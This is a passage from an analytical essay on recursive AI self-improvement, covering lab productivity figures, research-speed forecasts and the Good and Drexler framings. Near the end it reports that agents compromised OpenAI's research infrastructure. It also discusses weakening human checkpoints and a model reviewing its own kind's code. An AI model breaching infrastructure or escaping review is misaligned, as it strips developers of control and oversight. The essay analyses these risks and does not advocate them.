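Every experiment needs chips, so if agents can propose ten times as many experiments but the laboratory has compute for only twice as many, most of the proposals wait. Improvements like the new kernel help by reducing the compute each experiment needs. So does buying more chips, if someone will fund it. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called the industry's trillion-dollar spending a bet on recursive self-improvement and admitted that present revenue can't justify it.

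Long experiments limit the gain from faster thinking. Suppose a round of research takes ten days of planning and coding, then a 30-day training run. An AI that does the planning and coding in one day shortens the round from 40 days to 31, so research goes only 1.3 times as fast. Small test runs avoid much of this delay if their results carry over to large models.

Ideas also get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Recursive's system gained less than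 3% on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already made much of the possible improvement. A laboratory's $k$ depends on code that its engineers have already improved, so the smaller gain is a better guide to it.

Human work takes time as well. Anthropic's models produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Defining a task for a search can take longer than running the search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers ran a small search, found that the held-out results lagged behind the scores, looked for the cause, started a larger run, and then cleared new compute bottlenecks. They report a large overhead in building a good environment for the search. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months discovering which constraints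 their problems needed. A better model might do some of this work, which would raise $k$.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

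One of its experiments was close to a search for a learning algorithm. Agents looked for a way to let a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a method has to work at that scale before it can improve the next model.

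Anthropic considers judgement the largest remaining gap, and has tried to measure it. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases. But these were moments when the human had chosen badly. In a second set of 127 moments, when the human's next step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

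Anthropic argues that even if models never learn to choose good research directions, progress will still accelerate and compound when people focus on choosing directions and Claude does the rest. Amdahl's law suggests a limit to this. If choosing directions is 5% of the work and the rest becomes instantaneous, the laboratory works 20 times as fast but gets no faster unless AI also reduces the remaining 5%.

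On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. This figure measures the agents' running time rather than their output.

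The agents in the same account still depend on people. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone.

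Google DeepMind has given fewer numbers. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led the laboratory since August 2026, credits recursive self-improvement with Gemini's recent progress and faster releases. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the term here means AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), Kavukcuoglu told DeepMind's podcast that agents already control part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. He added that the laboratory was still far from a complete cycle without human intervention.

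Google hasn't disclosed how much compute the agents control or how much of Gemini's improvement came from them. The release schedule is weak evidence by itself, because a company can release models more often for commercial reasons.

### How much faster is the research?

None of these figures measures the speed of research directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The group starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. It assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling, so an uplift of 2 becomes 3, then 5, then 9.

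The forecast depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. In August the AI Futures Project reported a median estimate of 2 from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters. A study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey inside Anthropic had given an average of 4. If the true uplift were 1.1, the part above 1 would have to double more than three times for the uplift to reach 2.

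In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about $2^{0.8}$. Applying the same exponent to the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4.

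At 1.7 times the usual speed, a year's progress takes seven months. This is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of very rapid AI progress. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

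This is the most direct estimate of the loop's effect so far, but it rests on a rough judgement about one company. It also doesn't determine $k$. A laboratory that always worked 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI would make rapid but steady progress. The gains compound only if the extra progress raises that factor, and measuring this requires several estimates made in the same way over time.

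### Good, Drexler and the people in the loop

The mathematician I. J. Good described the best-known version of the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

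Good's argument applies even if a machine designs a separate successor instead of editing itself. But a series of improvements isn't enough for an explosion. If each gain is half the previous one ($k = 0.5$), every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first. An explosion requires each machine's advantage to make the next advance at least as large, or at least much quicker to find. That is plausible for a machine that meets Good's definition by being better than people at everything, but today's models still need help choosing what to work on.

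Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), separates recursive improvement from the idea of a self-improving agent. AI research consists of many tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code, and running and comparing tests. Different systems can automate these tasks one at a time, and each advance improves the tools for the next. The technology as a whole then improves recursively, although no single system improves itself or has self-improvement as a goal. In his view, people can automate AI research very thoroughly this way while still choosing what to build.

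AlphaEvolve fits this description well because it has a narrow task and a fixed evaluator, and engineers decide whether to use the result. The agents that laboratories reported on in 2026 fit it less well because they work for hours on many kinds of task, start other agents and, in DeepMind's case, control some of the compute. Drexler's argument still shows that fast improvement doesn't require an agent with plans for its own future, but companies may build one anyway.

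The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) reviews several such systems in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?") and concludes that AI has taken over much of the execution, while people still set the goals, tests and budgets. In this view, the quality of the evaluator limits how much the loop can improve a system. The loop works in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, but loses direction where "better" is hard to define.

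This describes the present systems well, but the gains can still compound with a person in the loop. If an engineer takes a week to approve each new optimiser, each round takes a week longer, but $k$ may not change. People break the loop only if they sometimes refuse approval, or if their backlog is so long that the extra output goes unused.

Developers can refuse. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training containers. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments, and over the following week the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline, so most of the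 compute moved to other research.

### Fixed or self-editing, at the scale of a laboratory

Whether any one program can edit itself matters little for forecasting. A fixed search for a better kernel and an agent that rewrites its own scaffold can both raise or lower $k$, by an amount that depends on what they find and how soon the laboratory uses it.

The distinction matters more for safety, because a fixed searcher gives people a natural place to stop before a result is used. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tiles had no effect on Gemini until engineers tested it and put it into the training code, whereas an agent that rewrites its own scaffold can use the change in its next step. The July incident at OpenAI shows how this protection can weaken, since a searcher stays fixed only as long as its agents can't access the code around them.

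The boundary also depends on what counts as the searcher. A whole laboratory proposes, tests and selects candidates, and it can replace its language model, tests, training code and tools between one model and the next. If the laboratory counts as the searcher, then it edits itself with its staff's approval, even if none of its programs edits itself.

That approval means less if people can no longer check what they approve. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters Anthropic's codebase. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, so it can find errors that people miss. It could also relieve the bottleneck in human review. But if people came to rely on it alone, Claude would be checking code that Claude had written, and the reviewer could miss errors caused by a weakness it shares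 with the model that wrote the code. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.
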